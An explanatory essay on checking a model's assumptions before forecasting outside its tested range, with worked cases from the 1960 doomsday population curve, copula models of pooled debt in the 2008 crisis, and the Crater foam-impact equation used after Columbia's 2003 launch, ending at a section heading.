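# Checking a formal model's assumptions before forecasting conditions it was not built for

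## Why a good record does not license a forecast for new conditions

A formal model is a set of equations, or an algorithm, that turns stated inputs into a prediction. Engineers use formal models to estimate the damage from an impact, and economists use them to estimate what a tax will do to prices. The builder of a model fits it to data and checks it under some range of conditions. People often want forecasts for conditions outside that range, such as a larger impact or an economy with a technology that no economy has had before. A good past record is only part of the evidence needed to judge whether the model will hold outside it. The rest comes from separate checks, which philosophers of science, statisticians and working modellers have developed largely independently.

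### A curve that fitted two thousand years of data

In 1960 three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois published a formula for the number of people on Earth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a single curve to them. The usual growth curves levelled off, on the ground that crowding makes animals compete. People can communicate and cooperate, the three argued, so a larger population might get better at feeding itself, and its growth rate would then rise with its size. (Growth models of AI takeoff contain a feedback of the same kind.) With the numbers filled in, the formula is

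N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical gap between curve and data was about 7 percent, over two millennia and several technological revolutions. The denominator reaches zero on 13 November 2026, and there the curve goes to infinity.

The paper is half a joke, and its subtitle makes the prediction conditional on growth continuing as before, but its reasoning about extrapolation is still worth following. Measured in years since the time of Christ, the predicted date was only 4 percent beyond the last observation. Technology had kept pace with population for more than a hundred generations, and von Foerster and colleagues concluded "with considerable confidence" that it would keep pace for at least three more.

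For a long time, new data supported the formula for world population. A list of follow-up papers on Stuart Umpleby's website includes one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that in 1994 there were still more people than the formula gave. The online essay *End of the world in 2026?* points out that the formula and the actual population diverged around 2000. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for that year, when the actual number was about 6.1 billion. For the start of 2025 it gives 96 billion, compared with an actual number of about 8 billion.

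*Calibration* means setting a model's adjustable numbers so that it fits observed data. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" did this for world population in 1960, with the values 1.79 × 10¹¹, 2026.87 and 0.99. *Validation* means checking the model's predictions against observations. The population counts of 1987 and 1994 provided a demanding validation because nobody had them in 1960. The *tested range* is the set of conditions under which the predictions have been checked, and *extrapolation* is using the model outside that range. The *target conditions* are the ones the forecast is about. The *forecast quantity* is the specific number or event that the decision needs predicted. For someone planning food supplies in 1994, that might be the population in 2025.

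Whether a formula appears to succeed depends on which quantity is checked. In 1994 the formula had the level of population about right, but it implied growth of 3 percent a year. The actual rate was about half that and had been falling, with interruptions, since the 1960s. The size of the extrapolation also depends on how it is measured. In years, it was 4 percent. In growth rates, it ran from 1.4 percent a year, the curve's value for 1958, to 53 percent a year at the start of 2025.

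Von Foerster and colleagues gave their date as 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, but that margin holds only if the curve has the right shape and the old population estimates are accurate. *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers change the numbers, and reports that a date near 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits reasonably well by eye.

### Friedman's case for going by the record

Friedman (1953), however, made a serious argument in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* for judging a theory only by its record. Critics had complained that the theory of the firm has businessmen calculating marginal costs and marginal revenues, which real businessmen do not literally do. Friedman thought the complaint irrelevant. He argued that a valuable theory explains much by little, so it leaves out nearly all the circumstances of the case, and its assumptions are bound to be false as descriptions.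 They need only be good enough approximations for the purpose in hand, and the only way to find out whether they are is to see whether the theory's predictions come true.

Friedman's example is a ball dropped from a roof. In a vacuum, a falling body travels a distance of s = ½gt² in t seconds, where g is about 32 feet per second per second. The air around the ball has a pressure of 15 pounds per square inch, while a vacuum has zero. Friedman called it foolish to ask whether 15 is close enough to zero by itself, because the number alone can't settle the question. The formula works for a compact ball dropped from a roof, so 15 is close enough in that case, but it fails badly for a feather, so there 15 is not.

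The formula for a falling body assumes a vacuum, yet it works well for a ball dropped from a roof. Friedman also considered a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, where the formula does worse even though the thinner air is closer to a vacuum. After the first 10,000 feet, the formula gives a speed of 800 feet per second and rising, whereas a real ball reaches its top speed well before it hits the ground. Drag grows with speed, but a ball dropped from a roof never gets fast enough for that to matter, so even a thousand successful drops from roofs would not have revealed the problem.

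Friedman accepted that a hypothesis includes a statement of the circumstances in which its formula works. But he insisted that people learn those circumstances by finding out where the formula fails, and that inspecting the assumptions cannot reveal them. This is a problem for forecasters, who have to decide before anyone has tested the formula in the new conditions. Friedman did briefly allow that people must sometimes judge before a decisive test is possible, and that they then have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the success of related hypotheses.

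In an essay reprinted in his *Philosophy of Economics Anthology*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the example of buying a used car to illustrate why a good record is not enough. Even a buyer who only wants a car that drives safely, economically and comfortably has reason to look under the hood after a road test, because the test is a small sample of the driving the buyer is paying for. A mechanic would have nothing to add if the buyer could observe the car's whole future in advance. Since that is impossible, a mechanic's opinion is useful, especially when the car has broken down or the buyer wants to use it in new circumstances.

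Hausman concedes part of Friedman's point. A broken air-conditioner does not matter in Alaska, and if a friend's old Mustang has run for seven years without trouble, the engine needs less scrutiny. But he still recommends looking under the hood when the owner plans a new use for the car. That seems right, because the seven years are evidence about the kind of driving the Mustang did in that time.

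In a 1963 comment, Herbert Simon proposed a "principle of continuity of approximation", which holds that if real conditions come close enough to a theory's assumptions, the theory's conclusions will be approximately correct. Galileo could reason about vacuums because the world sometimes comes close to one. Simon's principle gives forecasters a reason to inspect a model's assumptions, since they can measure how far the new conditions depart from them and judge whether the departure is too large for the decision at hand. They also need to choose the right measure. A ball dropped from 30,000 feet starts at a lower air pressure, and so closer to a vacuum, than a ball dropped from a roof. But the drag on it soon becomes larger relative to its weight, and drag is what makes a prediction that assumes a vacuum inaccurate.

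### Negligible, out of bounds, or provisional

Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, traced Friedman's position to a failure to distinguish three sorts of assumption. A negligibility assumption states that some factor has a negligible effect on the thing under study, for instance that air makes no appreciable difference to a ball dropped from a roof. A domain assumption states where the theory applies, for instance only to compact bodies at low speeds. A heuristic assumption is a step in working the theory out, such as supposing there is no air while deriving the formula, then adding drag afterwards.

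The words "assume there is no air" can mean three things, and each requires something different of a forecaster. They can mean that air has a negligible effect, in which case somebody has to show that the effect stays negligible in the target conditions. They can mean that the model applies only where there is no air, in which case the forecaster has to check whether the target conditions fall inside that domain. Or they can describe a provisional step in building the model, in which case the model is unfinished and its answer is not yet a forecast.

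Productivity measurement shows the harm a mix-up can do. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, analyses Robert Solow's 1957 method in detail. The method calculates productivity growth as output growth minus the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share in costs. Cost shares depend on marginal cost, which statistical agencies do not report, so Solow assumed perfect competition, under which price equals marginal cost and an input's share of revenue equals its share of costs.

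Suppose an industry charges 25 percent more than marginal cost, and labour makes up 75 percent of its costs. Labour's share of revenue is then 60 percent. In a boom the industry takes on 4 percent more labour, while capital and technology stay the same, and output grows by 3 percent. Solow's formula subtracts 60 percent of 4, or 2.4, from output growth and counts the remaining 0.6 percent as productivity growth, even though technology has not changed. In a slump, the formula shows a false fall in productivity.

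Measured productivity in the United States rose in booms and fell in recessions. Someone who took perfect competition for a negligibility assumption would read that pattern as a fact about technology. Robert Hall dropped the assumption in the 1980s and argued that it had at least partly produced the pattern. In 1995, Werner Roeger found that allowing for the mark-up of price over cost explained more than 90 percent of the difference between two versions of Solow's measure that should in theory agree. Hindriks calls Solow's use of perfect competition a *tractability* assumption, one that economists make because they cannot solve the problem without it. It closely resembles Musgrave's heuristic assumptions, and it is unreliable under new conditions. If the industry above charged double its marginal cost, the same boom would produce 1.5 percent of spurious productivity growth instead of 0.6.

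Von Foerster and colleagues made a similar slip with the population curve. They treated limits on food and land as negligible, and had a hundred generations of evidence for doing so. They were more careful when they ran the curve backwards. It puts the first human being some 200 billion years ago, and they remarked that the assumption that people communicate loses some of its meaning that far back. They recognised this as a domain assumption with a lower limit, but it also had an upper limit.

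### Adequate for what?

If the same assumption can be harmless in one use and ruinous in another, it makes little sense to call a model valid without saying for what use. The philosopher Wendy Parker has argued this about climate models, which their own builders know to be wrong in places. On her view, evidence can support the claim that a model is adequate for a particular purpose, but not the model as such. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, take up her phrase and argue that how good a model has to be depends on the decision it will inform and the consequences of doing nothing.

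Today's weather models forecast tomorrow's weather well, and one could in principle run stably for a year. Its forecast for this date next year would be less informative than the historical spread of temperatures for the season. The equations are the same in both uses, but the model is adequate only for the first. Friedman gives an example that Parker could also have used. A chalk mark on a blackboard is a line if it stands for a demand curve, a surface if it colours in a country on a map, and a volume to a chalk manufacturer.

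A model's record is always for a particular purpose, and a new use may be a new purpose even when the names of the model and its inputs stay the same. In 2003, the engineers assessing damage to the space shuttle Columbia had a model with a record on small debris, but they needed an answer about a large piece.

### The extrapolator's circle

Checking a model's adequacy in advance seems to involve a circle, which the philosopher Daniel Steel called the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Toxicologists give a suspected carcinogen to rats because they do not know what it does to people. Before they can trust the result, they have to know that rats and people respond alike. But to know that, it seems, they would have to know how people respond, and then they would not need the rats. The same problem arises with a formal model. Forecasters use it because they do not know how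 the target will behave, but to be sure that the model applies, they need to know how the target behaves.

Steel answers that partial knowledge of the target is often enough. A toxicologist who understands each step by which the chemical causes cancer in rats can compare rats and people at the steps where they are likely to differ and where a difference would change the outcome. For example, researchers can study in a dish how human liver cells break down the chemical, without exposing anyone to it.

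The same check, made in 1960, would have shown without any forecast of population that the population curve had to fail before 2025. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the fatal date, so it passes 50 percent a year about two years before that date. Roughly half of all people are female, so if every female, whatever her age, had a child every year and nobody ever died, population would grow by about 50 percent a year. This argument gives only the latest date by which the curve had to fail. It could not have shown that the curve would fail some twenty-five years earlier.

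### Two ways out of model-land

Thompson and Smith's "model-land" is an imaginary place where modellers test simulations against other simulations and every problem is well posed. Probabilities there are frequencies in model runs, and they are correct if the model is. Model-land excludes any "Big Surprise", an event that the model cannot produce. Before 2007, many central banks used models of the economy that had no financial sector. Thompson and Smith suggest that this may have ruled out a banking collapse in the models while a real one was approaching.

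How to get from a model's results to a forecast about the real world depends on how much feedback is available. Thompson and Smith call a task "weather-like" when the same forecasting system makes hundreds or thousands of forecasts and the outcomes soon come in, as with tomorrow's temperature or the closing price of crude oil. A "climate-like" task offers a single forecast, or one whose outcome arrives long after the model has gone out of use. Forecasting how the euro would respond if Greece left the eurozone is climate-like, because there are no past departures to score a model on.

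In weather-like tasks, modellers can test a model by repeatedly forecasting data that was not used to build it and scoring the results. The scores show the average error and the lead time after which the forecasts stop being useful. Thompson and Smith worked with humanitarian organisations on heatwaves in Pakistan, where a reasonably confident forecast is possible several days ahead, which is enough time to release money and protect vulnerable people. For other hazards, they expect that the forecast will sometimes contain negligible information. In those cases, they would rather set the model aside than use it because it is the best available.

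Thompson and Smith argue that in climate-like tasks, moving from model output to a forecast about the world requires expert judgement about how the model relates to the world. Their main example comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its models produced a central 90 percent range for global temperature in 2100, but the panel's experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-in-three chance of falling inside it. Their judgement, rather than any calculation inside the models, raised the chance of an outcome outside the range from one in ten to about one in three. Leaving the range unchanged would also have been a judgement because, as Thompson and Smith point out, taking model output at face value means judging that the model's structure is perfect.

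Thompson and Smith argue that in chaotic systems small errors grow, whether they are in the starting conditions or in the equations. For these systems, they therefore reject Simon's hope that nearly correct equations need only a small correction. Forecasters can cope with a small error in the starting conditions by running the model from many slightly different starts, but this does not cover an error in the equations. Thompson and Smith call the growth of errors in the equations the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect. They allow that an imperfect model may give useful forecasts for quite a long time. It is not obvious how much of their result applies to models that are not chaotic.

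Relying on expert judgement has an evident weakness, because experts on a climate-like question get no more feedback than their models do. Thompson and Smith propose basing the judgement on things that can be checked: how well the model reproduces the past, which phenomena it handles worst, and what it leaves out. They add that a bad fit to old data can be strong evidence that a model is inadequate, but a good fit is only weak evidence that it is adequate.

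The same model can be used for both sorts of task. Each new count of the world's population tested the 1960 curve, much as each day's weather tests a forecast, and the curve did well for more than thirty years. A demographer who relied on that record in 1994 would have been about right in forecasting the population of 1995, but wrong by a factor of twelve for 2025.

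## Listing the assumptions and finding the ones the forecast depends on

Von Foerster and colleagues openly stated the main assumption behind their population curve, that technology would keep pace with the number of people. Most modelers explain less of their reasoning. An assumption has to be written down before anyone can compare it with new conditions, so the work starts with a list. Many of the assumptions on it will turn out not to matter. The forecaster is looking for the *load-bearing* ones, whose failure would change the forecast enough to change the decision.

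### The procedure on a two-bond security

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, start with a minimal version of the securities that failed in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, small enough to take through the whole procedure by hand. Two bonds each pay a dollar, or nothing if the borrower defaults. An issuer pools them and sells two claims on the pool, called *tranches*. The junior tranche takes the first dollar of losses, so it fails if either bond defaults, while the senior tranche fails only if both do. If each bond has a 10 percent chance of default and the defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 1 percent chance of failing.

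The forecaster first states the forecast quantity and the decision that depends on it. Suppose a fund will buy the senior tranche if the tranche's chance of failing is below 5 percent. The forecast quantity is then the chance that both bonds default while the fund holds the tranche. The wording matters because a question can contain assumptions of its own. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a manual for analysts, gives the example "Where is the WMD in Iraq?", which contains the assumption that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. A fund that asked how much the tranche would lose in a mild recession would be assuming that the recession will be mild.

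Next the forecaster lists the model's assumptions. Some are in the equations. Multiplying 10 percent by 10 percent assumes that the defaults are independent. Others are in the data. If the 10 percent comes from the records of past borrowers, using it assumes that new borrowers will resemble them. The choice of variables adds more, since this model doesn't allow for a borrower who repays early or a bond that still pays 50 cents after a default. The model also omits lending standards, which amounts to holding them constant.

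For each assumption on the list, the forecaster asks what would make it false in the target conditions. Asking whether it is true doesn't help because, as Friedman pointed out, nearly all of a useful model's assumptions are false as descriptions. The answers should be recognisable events. For example, a recession would make the defaults dependent because it would hit both borrowers at once, and fierce competition between lenders might bring in weaker borrowers than those in the records.

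The last step is *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing the assumptions and watching the answer. Let p be each bond's chance of default, and let c be the correlation between the defaults, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the bonds always default together. From the definition of correlation that Coval and colleagues use, the chance that both bonds default is

p² + c × p(1 − p)

If p doubles to 20 percent, the senior tranche's chance of failing rises from 1 percent to 4 percent. If c rises from 0 to 0.3 instead, the chance is 3.7 percent. The fund would still buy in either case. But if both change, the chance is 8.8 percent, and the fund should not buy. A forecaster who varied the assumptions only one at a time would have reported that the decision depended on neither.

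The most important pairs of assumptions to test are those where a single event would break both, as a recession would here. Twenty assumptions make 190 pairs. A forecaster can test them all if the model runs in a second, but has to choose among them if the model is slow. The list of events that would break each assumption shows which pairs to try first.

### Finding assumptions that nobody wrote down

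Sensitivity analysis can't test an assumption that is missing from the list. RAND, an American research organisation, worked on this problem for the US Army, whose plans have to last for years. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) describes the resulting method, which is the source of the term "load-bearing". Planners list a plan's assumptions, then pick out those that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan depends on them, and *vulnerable*, meaning plausible events could overturn them. In Dewar's example, a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio depends on the other person being free. That assumption is vulnerable for a first date but fairly safe for a spouse's birthday.

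Planners then prepare for the vulnerable assumptions to fail. They choose *signposts*, which are events or thresholds that would show an assumption breaking, such as a forecast of rain on the morning of the dinner. A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, such as getting an unreliable car repaired. A hedging action prepares for its failure, such as asking to borrow a neighbour's car. Someone forecasting with a model usually can't take shaping actions, but can choose signposts before issuing the forecast.

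Dewar recommends looking for hidden assumptions by showing the list to outsiders with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of". An outsider may add something that seemed too obvious to write down, such as the assumption that the guest likes seafood. Dewar also warns that explicit assumptions can become implicit as they are absorbed into an organisation's routines. This seems especially likely with models, since the people who run a model often didn't build it.

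In late 2000 Dewar's team told a manufacturing company that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback, but agreed to think about a downturn. The market turned before the company had finished doing so. Dewar's evidence is mostly cases like this one, and he concedes that it is hard to count the surprises a method has prevented.

Intelligence analysts use a similar routine, the *key assumptions check*, in which they write down the assumptions behind a judgement and ask the same questions about each. According to an online guide, *Key Assumptions Check*, these include how confident the analysts are and why, what information would undermine the assumption, whether it could have been true in the past but less so now, and whether the judgement would change if the assumption were wrong. The question about the past is well suited to formal models because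 calibration data always come from the past.

The guide illustrates the check with the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, when investigators assumed the sniper was a lone white man with military training in a white van. Using the check, they would have split this assumption into separate claims, each needing its own evidence. The attackers were in fact two snipers, both black, in a blue Chevrolet. Splitting is also useful for a model's assumptions. For example, "Defaults behave as they did in the 1990s" is at least two claims, one about how often borrowers default and another about how often they default together.

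### Whether structured checks improve judgement

Few experiments have tested whether the routines help analysts see which assumption to question before the event, when it is harder to see than afterwards. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, complain that structured techniques have multiplied while hardly anyone has tested them. Intelligence agencies adopted most of them because they looked sensible and seemed better than nothing.

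RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* reports a preliminary review of a small sample of intelligence publications. The minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes than the others. But some of them still didn't make their key assumptions clear, which is discouraging because the techniques are meant to expose assumptions. The review also can't separate the effect of the techniques from differences in the analysts who choose them, and covering more outcomes doesn't necessarily make a forecast more accurate.

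The experimental results are mixed. In the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, analysts compare each piece of evidence with every hypothesis and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. According to an online summary of *Assessing the Value*, a 2004 MITRE study found that this technique reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, only in people without a professional background in intelligence. The summary also reports that developing scenarios made predictions less accurate in two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and that in a 2001 study, appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in their existing view.

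*Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* (2023) had a better result. A structured technique helped participants notice critical information they might otherwise have missed, and their accuracy improved.

Dhami and colleagues (2019) identify a flaw in the analysis of competing hypotheses that may explain some of the disappointment. The technique counts the evidence against each hypothesis but gives no guidance on how likely each one was initially. When one hypothesis starts out far more probable than the rest, the count can favour the wrong one. Mandel and colleagues see more promise in correcting judgements after analysts make them. An earlier study found that analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, and that moving their probabilities towards 0 or 100 percent removed much of the bias. But this correction needs a record of scored forecasts, which doesn't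 exist for what Thompson and Smith call climate-like tasks.

None of these experiments tested the key assumptions check or lists of a formal model's assumptions. Such a list may help more than the techniques they did test, because a forecaster who doubts an assumption can change it and run the model again. An intelligence analyst has to judge how much difference the assumption makes, and that kind of judgement was hard to improve in the experiments. Tetlock's results are a reason not to use imagined failures to estimate probabilities, but they don't count against Dewar's use of scenarios to find out what preparations a failure would require.

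### One number for a whole pool

The securities of the 2000s pooled a hundred bonds or thousands of mortgages. Rating agencies had spent a century assessing bonds one at a time, which, as Coval and colleagues point out, didn't require any view on how defaults were correlated. When the agencies began to rate tranches, their ratings depended on assumptions about that correlation, though they kept the same scale from AAA downwards.

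Suppose a bank has estimated, for each borrower separately, the chance of default by any given date. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, notes that these estimates don't determine the chance that borrowers default together. Many joint patterns are compatible with them, so someone has to choose one. Li proposed doing this with a *copula*, a function that combines the separate probabilities into a joint one. He told Puccetti and Scherer (2018), who interviewed him for *Copulas, credit portfolios, and the broken heart syndrome*, that he got the idea from actuaries pricing annuities for married couples. Actuaries had treated the two lives as independent, but a death in a couple raises the risk for the survivor.

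In the Gaussian version, each borrower draws a hidden score from a bell curve. A borrower with a 5 percent chance of defaulting does so if the score falls in the lowest 5 percent. A single number sets the correlation between scores. When it is zero, the scores are unrelated, and when it is one, every borrower has the same score, so in a pool of equally risky borrowers either all default or none do.

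For a company, the score stands for the change in the value of its assets. Share prices give some indication of how companies' asset values move together, but households have no share price. The formula can use a different correlation for each pair of borrowers, but traders preferred a single correlation for the whole pool. In a pool of 100 loans, that one correlation covers 4,950 pairs and has to account for every reason any two borrowers might get into trouble at the same time, including recessions, falling house prices and the closure of a local factory.

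The number is also easy to misread because it is the correlation between the scores, which is usually much larger than the correlation between actual defaults. In one of Li's examples, a setting of 0.1 gives a correlation between defaults of 0.021 over six months and 0.038 over a year. An inventory entry with only "correlation: 0.1" is therefore incomplete.

### How small errors changed the ratings

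Coval and colleagues used a simplified version of the industry's standard model to simulate securities similar to those banks were selling. They made 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years and paid half its value if it defaulted. They set the correlation at 0.20 within each pool and at zero between pools. In each pool, a junior tranche took losses up to 6 percent of the pool's value, a middle or *mezzanine* tranche took losses from 6 to 12 percent, and a senior tranche took any losses beyond that.

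They then rated each tranche by comparing how often it failed in the simulation with how often rated corporate bonds had defaulted in the past. The bonds in the pool were just below investment grade, the level that many cautious investors require. The senior tranche, which made up 88 percent of each pool, was rated AAA. The mezzanine tranche had about a 2 percent chance of failing and got the lowest investment-grade rating, in the BBB range.

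Issuers often repeated the process, so Coval and colleagues did too. They pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided the new pool in the same proportions. The new mezzanine tranche was also rated AAA, though all its material came from the bottom of investment grade. The table gives the ratings that result from changing one number at a time. Ratings below BBB are speculative and run from BB down through B, CCC and CC to C.

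| Change | Senior, first round | Mezzanine, first round | Mezzanine, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| Default probability 7.5% instead of 5% | AAA | B | BBB |
| Default probability 10% | A | CCC | Below the scale |
| Correlation 0.40 instead of 0.20 | A | BB | B |
| Correlation 0.60 | BBB | B | C |

A default probability of 7.5 percent would hardly change the bonds' rating, but it would lower the second-round tranche from the top of the scale to the edge of investment grade. At 10 percent, that tranche would lose half its expected payoff. The tranche's rating falls so far partly because the investment grades are very close together. Yearly default rates for the ten grades from AAA to the bottom of BBB range only from 0.02 to 0.75 percent, so assigning a rating requires an extremely precise estimate.

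Which assumptions matter depends on the decision, even for a single tranche. When the default probability doubles to 10 percent, the first-round senior tranche loses 0.01 percent of its expected payoff. An investor who plans to hold it to maturity can ignore the error, but a fund whose rules allow only AAA securities has to sell because the rating has dropped to A.

The simulation also shows that a forecaster who tries only the two ends of a range, here correlations of zero and one, can miss the worst case. The first-round mezzanine tranche loses value as the correlation rises to 0.80, where the tranche is worth about 10 percent less than at the start. Above that, it recovers because more of the risk passes to the senior tranche.

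Coval and colleagues assumed zero correlation between pools and never varied that assumption. Much of the second-round tranches' apparent safety depends on it, because 40 mezzanine tranches seldom fail together if their pools are independent. A national fall in house prices would raise defaults in every pool at once, so the table probably understates how fragile the second-round tranches were.

Lending to subprime borrowers, those with weak credit records, grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so there was little history for estimating their defaults. Over roughly the same period, securities built from other structured securities grew from 2.6 percent to 55 percent of the market for such pooled debt. According to Coval and colleagues, all the errors then hurt investors. Mortgages in a pool tended to come from the same regions and the same years, borrowers had become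 less creditworthy, and forced sales reduced what lenders could recover.

In 2007 the rating agency Moody's downgraded 31 percent of the tranches it had rated in securities of this type, including 14 percent of those it had first rated AAA. Of the 30 such tranches that the bank Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 went from AAA to junk. An index of BBB tranches from subprime mortgages made in early 2007 fell from above 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

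A signpost, in Dewar's sense, had appeared before the crash, when Li was leading a team that modelled subprime mortgages for a bank. He told Puccetti and Scherer that the team soon found new mortgages defaulting at three to five times the rate of older ones, and sometimes six or seven times. Tripling the default probability in the simulation would raise it to 15 percent, worse than any row in the table. The market was still pricing the securities as if nothing had changed. Li adds that good modellers couldn't necessarily get their warnings to a firm's senior management. UBS employed one of the industry's most highly ranked mortgage analysts and still had one of the largest subprime losses on Wall Street.

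The securities were also peripheral to two groups of specialists, those who evaluated mortgage securities and those who evaluated pools of corporate debt. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie therefore calls them "a kind of epistemic orphan". An inventory might have helped by requiring someone's name beside each assumption.

### When the equation itself is wrong

The sensitivity tests on the tranches changed the numbers in a formula but kept the formula fixed. Changing the numbers in the 1960 population curve can move the date when it reaches infinity to 2100, but the curve still reaches infinity at every setting that predicts accelerating growth, so forecasting a population that levels off requires a different curve.

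For pooled bonds, the problem can appear with as few as three. Suppose that each bond has a 10 percent chance of default and that the defaults are uncorrelated. Coval and colleagues calculate that a senior tranche that fails only if all three bonds default has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, assuming the defaults are fully independent. But zero correlation between each pair doesn't guarantee full independence. If the third bond always defaults when any two do, each bond can still default 10 percent of the time and each pair 1 percent of the time, as before, but the senior tranche now fails 1 percent of the time, ten times as often.

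Records of single bonds and of pairs would look the same in both worlds, however long the records were. Fitting the Gaussian formula to them would give a correlation of zero and an answer of 0.1 percent. Raising the correlation as a precaution would make the tranche look riskier but contradict the evidence on pairs, so a careful forecaster might rule it out.

To test the form of an equation, a forecaster replaces it with another, fits the new version to the same data, and compares the two answers in the target conditions. Forecasters can do the same with curves fitted to AI trends. Li's paper lists several alternative copulas and explains that a fair comparison holds the rank correlation fixed. Rank correlation measures how consistently better outcomes for one borrower go with better outcomes for another. Any remaining difference then comes from the shape of the formula. If two forms fit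 the past equally well but give different forecasts, the data don't show which is right, and the forecaster should report both answers.

The usual complaint about the Gaussian form is that it makes joint catastrophes too rare. If one borrower has a terrible score, the chance that another has an equally terrible one shrinks towards zero as the scores get worse. Analysts at Lehman Brothers argued for a related form, the Student's t copula, in which the link between extreme scores persists. But Li reports that users found little difference when they valued tranches with it, and he cites later work in which it matched market prices less well.

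Agreement between two such similar formulas is only mildly reassuring, because they can share a mistake. Both treat a borrower as someone who either defaults or doesn't. Li argues that this is wrong for mortgages, which can also end in early repayment and which depend on interest rates and house prices. Some people in the industry worked around this by assuming a fixed rate of early repayment. Li's own team used a different kind of model for subprime loans, one that included house prices. In his view, changing the copula would not have prevented the crisis.

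Li has a personal stake in the question, because Wired's *The formula that killed Wall Street* blamed his formula, the Gaussian copula, for the crash. He says it had nothing to do with the subprime crisis. That seems too strong, since he also says that all three major rating agencies adopted it around 2004 or 2005. He is more convincing on the narrower point that no choice of copula would have put house prices into the model.

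The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears drew on 114 interviews with market participants for *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (2014) and its companion article, *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (2014). They found modellers who were sometimes highly critical of Gaussian copulas and did not accept the results blindly.

An equation is probably missing something if a number that should stay fixed has to change from one use to the next. The modellers had at least one such warning in their own calibrations. A pool contains one set of borrowers, so if the formula were right, one correlation should explain the prices of all its tranches. In practice, traders used a method called base correlation, which allowed different correlations for different levels of seniority. In 2005, when investors were worried about defaults in the car industry, even this method failed to match the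 prices of some mezzanine tranches.

The prices may also have been wrong. Li thought so in one case in 2005, and advised a trader in London to sell insurance against losses on the riskiest tranche and buy it on the mezzanine tranches. The trader made more than $10 million within a few days.

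## Comparing the new conditions with the range the model was tested on

A forecaster can compare the target conditions with a model's tested range using only the test records and a description of the new case, without knowing why the model succeeds. In January 2003 the engineers assessing the damage to the space shuttle Columbia had both, and they reported the comparison on the last line of a slide.

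### The foam and the equation

About 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Analysts noticed the strike on film the next day, and engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, set out to estimate the damage. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the engineers estimated that the foam measured either 20 by 20 by 2 inches or 20 by 16 by 6 inches and was moving at about 750 feet per second. These estimates later proved accurate, so bad measurements did not cause the problem with the forecast.

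To get from size and speed to damage, the engineers used an equation called Crater. Its original version dates from 1966, when engineers on the Apollo programme needed to estimate damage from micrometeoroids. Between 1979 and 1985 engineers adapted it to the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. The equation is

p = K × d × (L/d)^0.45 × (V − V*)^(2/3)

where p is the depth to which a projectile penetrates the tile. The projectile has length L and diameter d. V is the part of its velocity at right angles to the surface, and V* is the velocity it needs to break through the tile's coating. The factor K depends on the materials:

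K = 0.0195 × ρP^0.27 / (ρT^(1/6) × ST^(1/4))

Here ρP is the projectile's density, ρT is the tile's density, ST is the tile's compressive strength, and 0.0195 is an empirical constant.

Engineers had compared Crater with ice-drop tests from 1978 and with foam tests from 1979 and 1999. No projectile in these tests was larger than 3 cubic inches, and each hit a single tile. Engineers didn't test larger pieces because nobody believed such debris could hit the shuttle. That belief was hard to defend by 1999, since a 19-by-12-inch piece of foam had come off the same part of the tank in 1983 and a 26-by-10-inch piece in 1992.

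The table compares the limits of Crater's tests and inputs with the foam that hit Columbia, using the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's figures.

| Quantity | Tested or validated range | Columbia's foam | Inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | About 1,200 cubic inches | No |
| Diameter (d) | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches | No |
| Length-to-diameter ratio (L/d) | 1 to 20 | 3.3 | Yes |
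| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot | Yes |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second | Yes |

Three of the four projectile inputs were within their limits, and the fourth, diameter, was three times its upper limit. Someone who checked only those inputs might have called this a moderate extrapolation. But the projectile's volume, which is not an input to the equation, was 400 times larger than anything in the tests, or 640 times larger by the higher of the engineers' estimates. A range check should therefore include quantities that combine several inputs, such as volume, weight and energy, whenever they could affect the outcome.

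Even the validated limits allow pieces much larger than any that were tested. A foam cylinder 2 inches across and 40 inches long satisfies the limits on both diameter and L/d, but its volume is about 126 cubic inches, 42 times that of the largest test piece. Separate limits on each input allow every combination of values within them, including many that nobody has tried.

Crater produced results quickly. Other programs could handle a wider range of sizes and materials, but NASA and Boeing had not approved them, because engineers would have needed time to check the programs' results against tests.

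### What "conservative" meant

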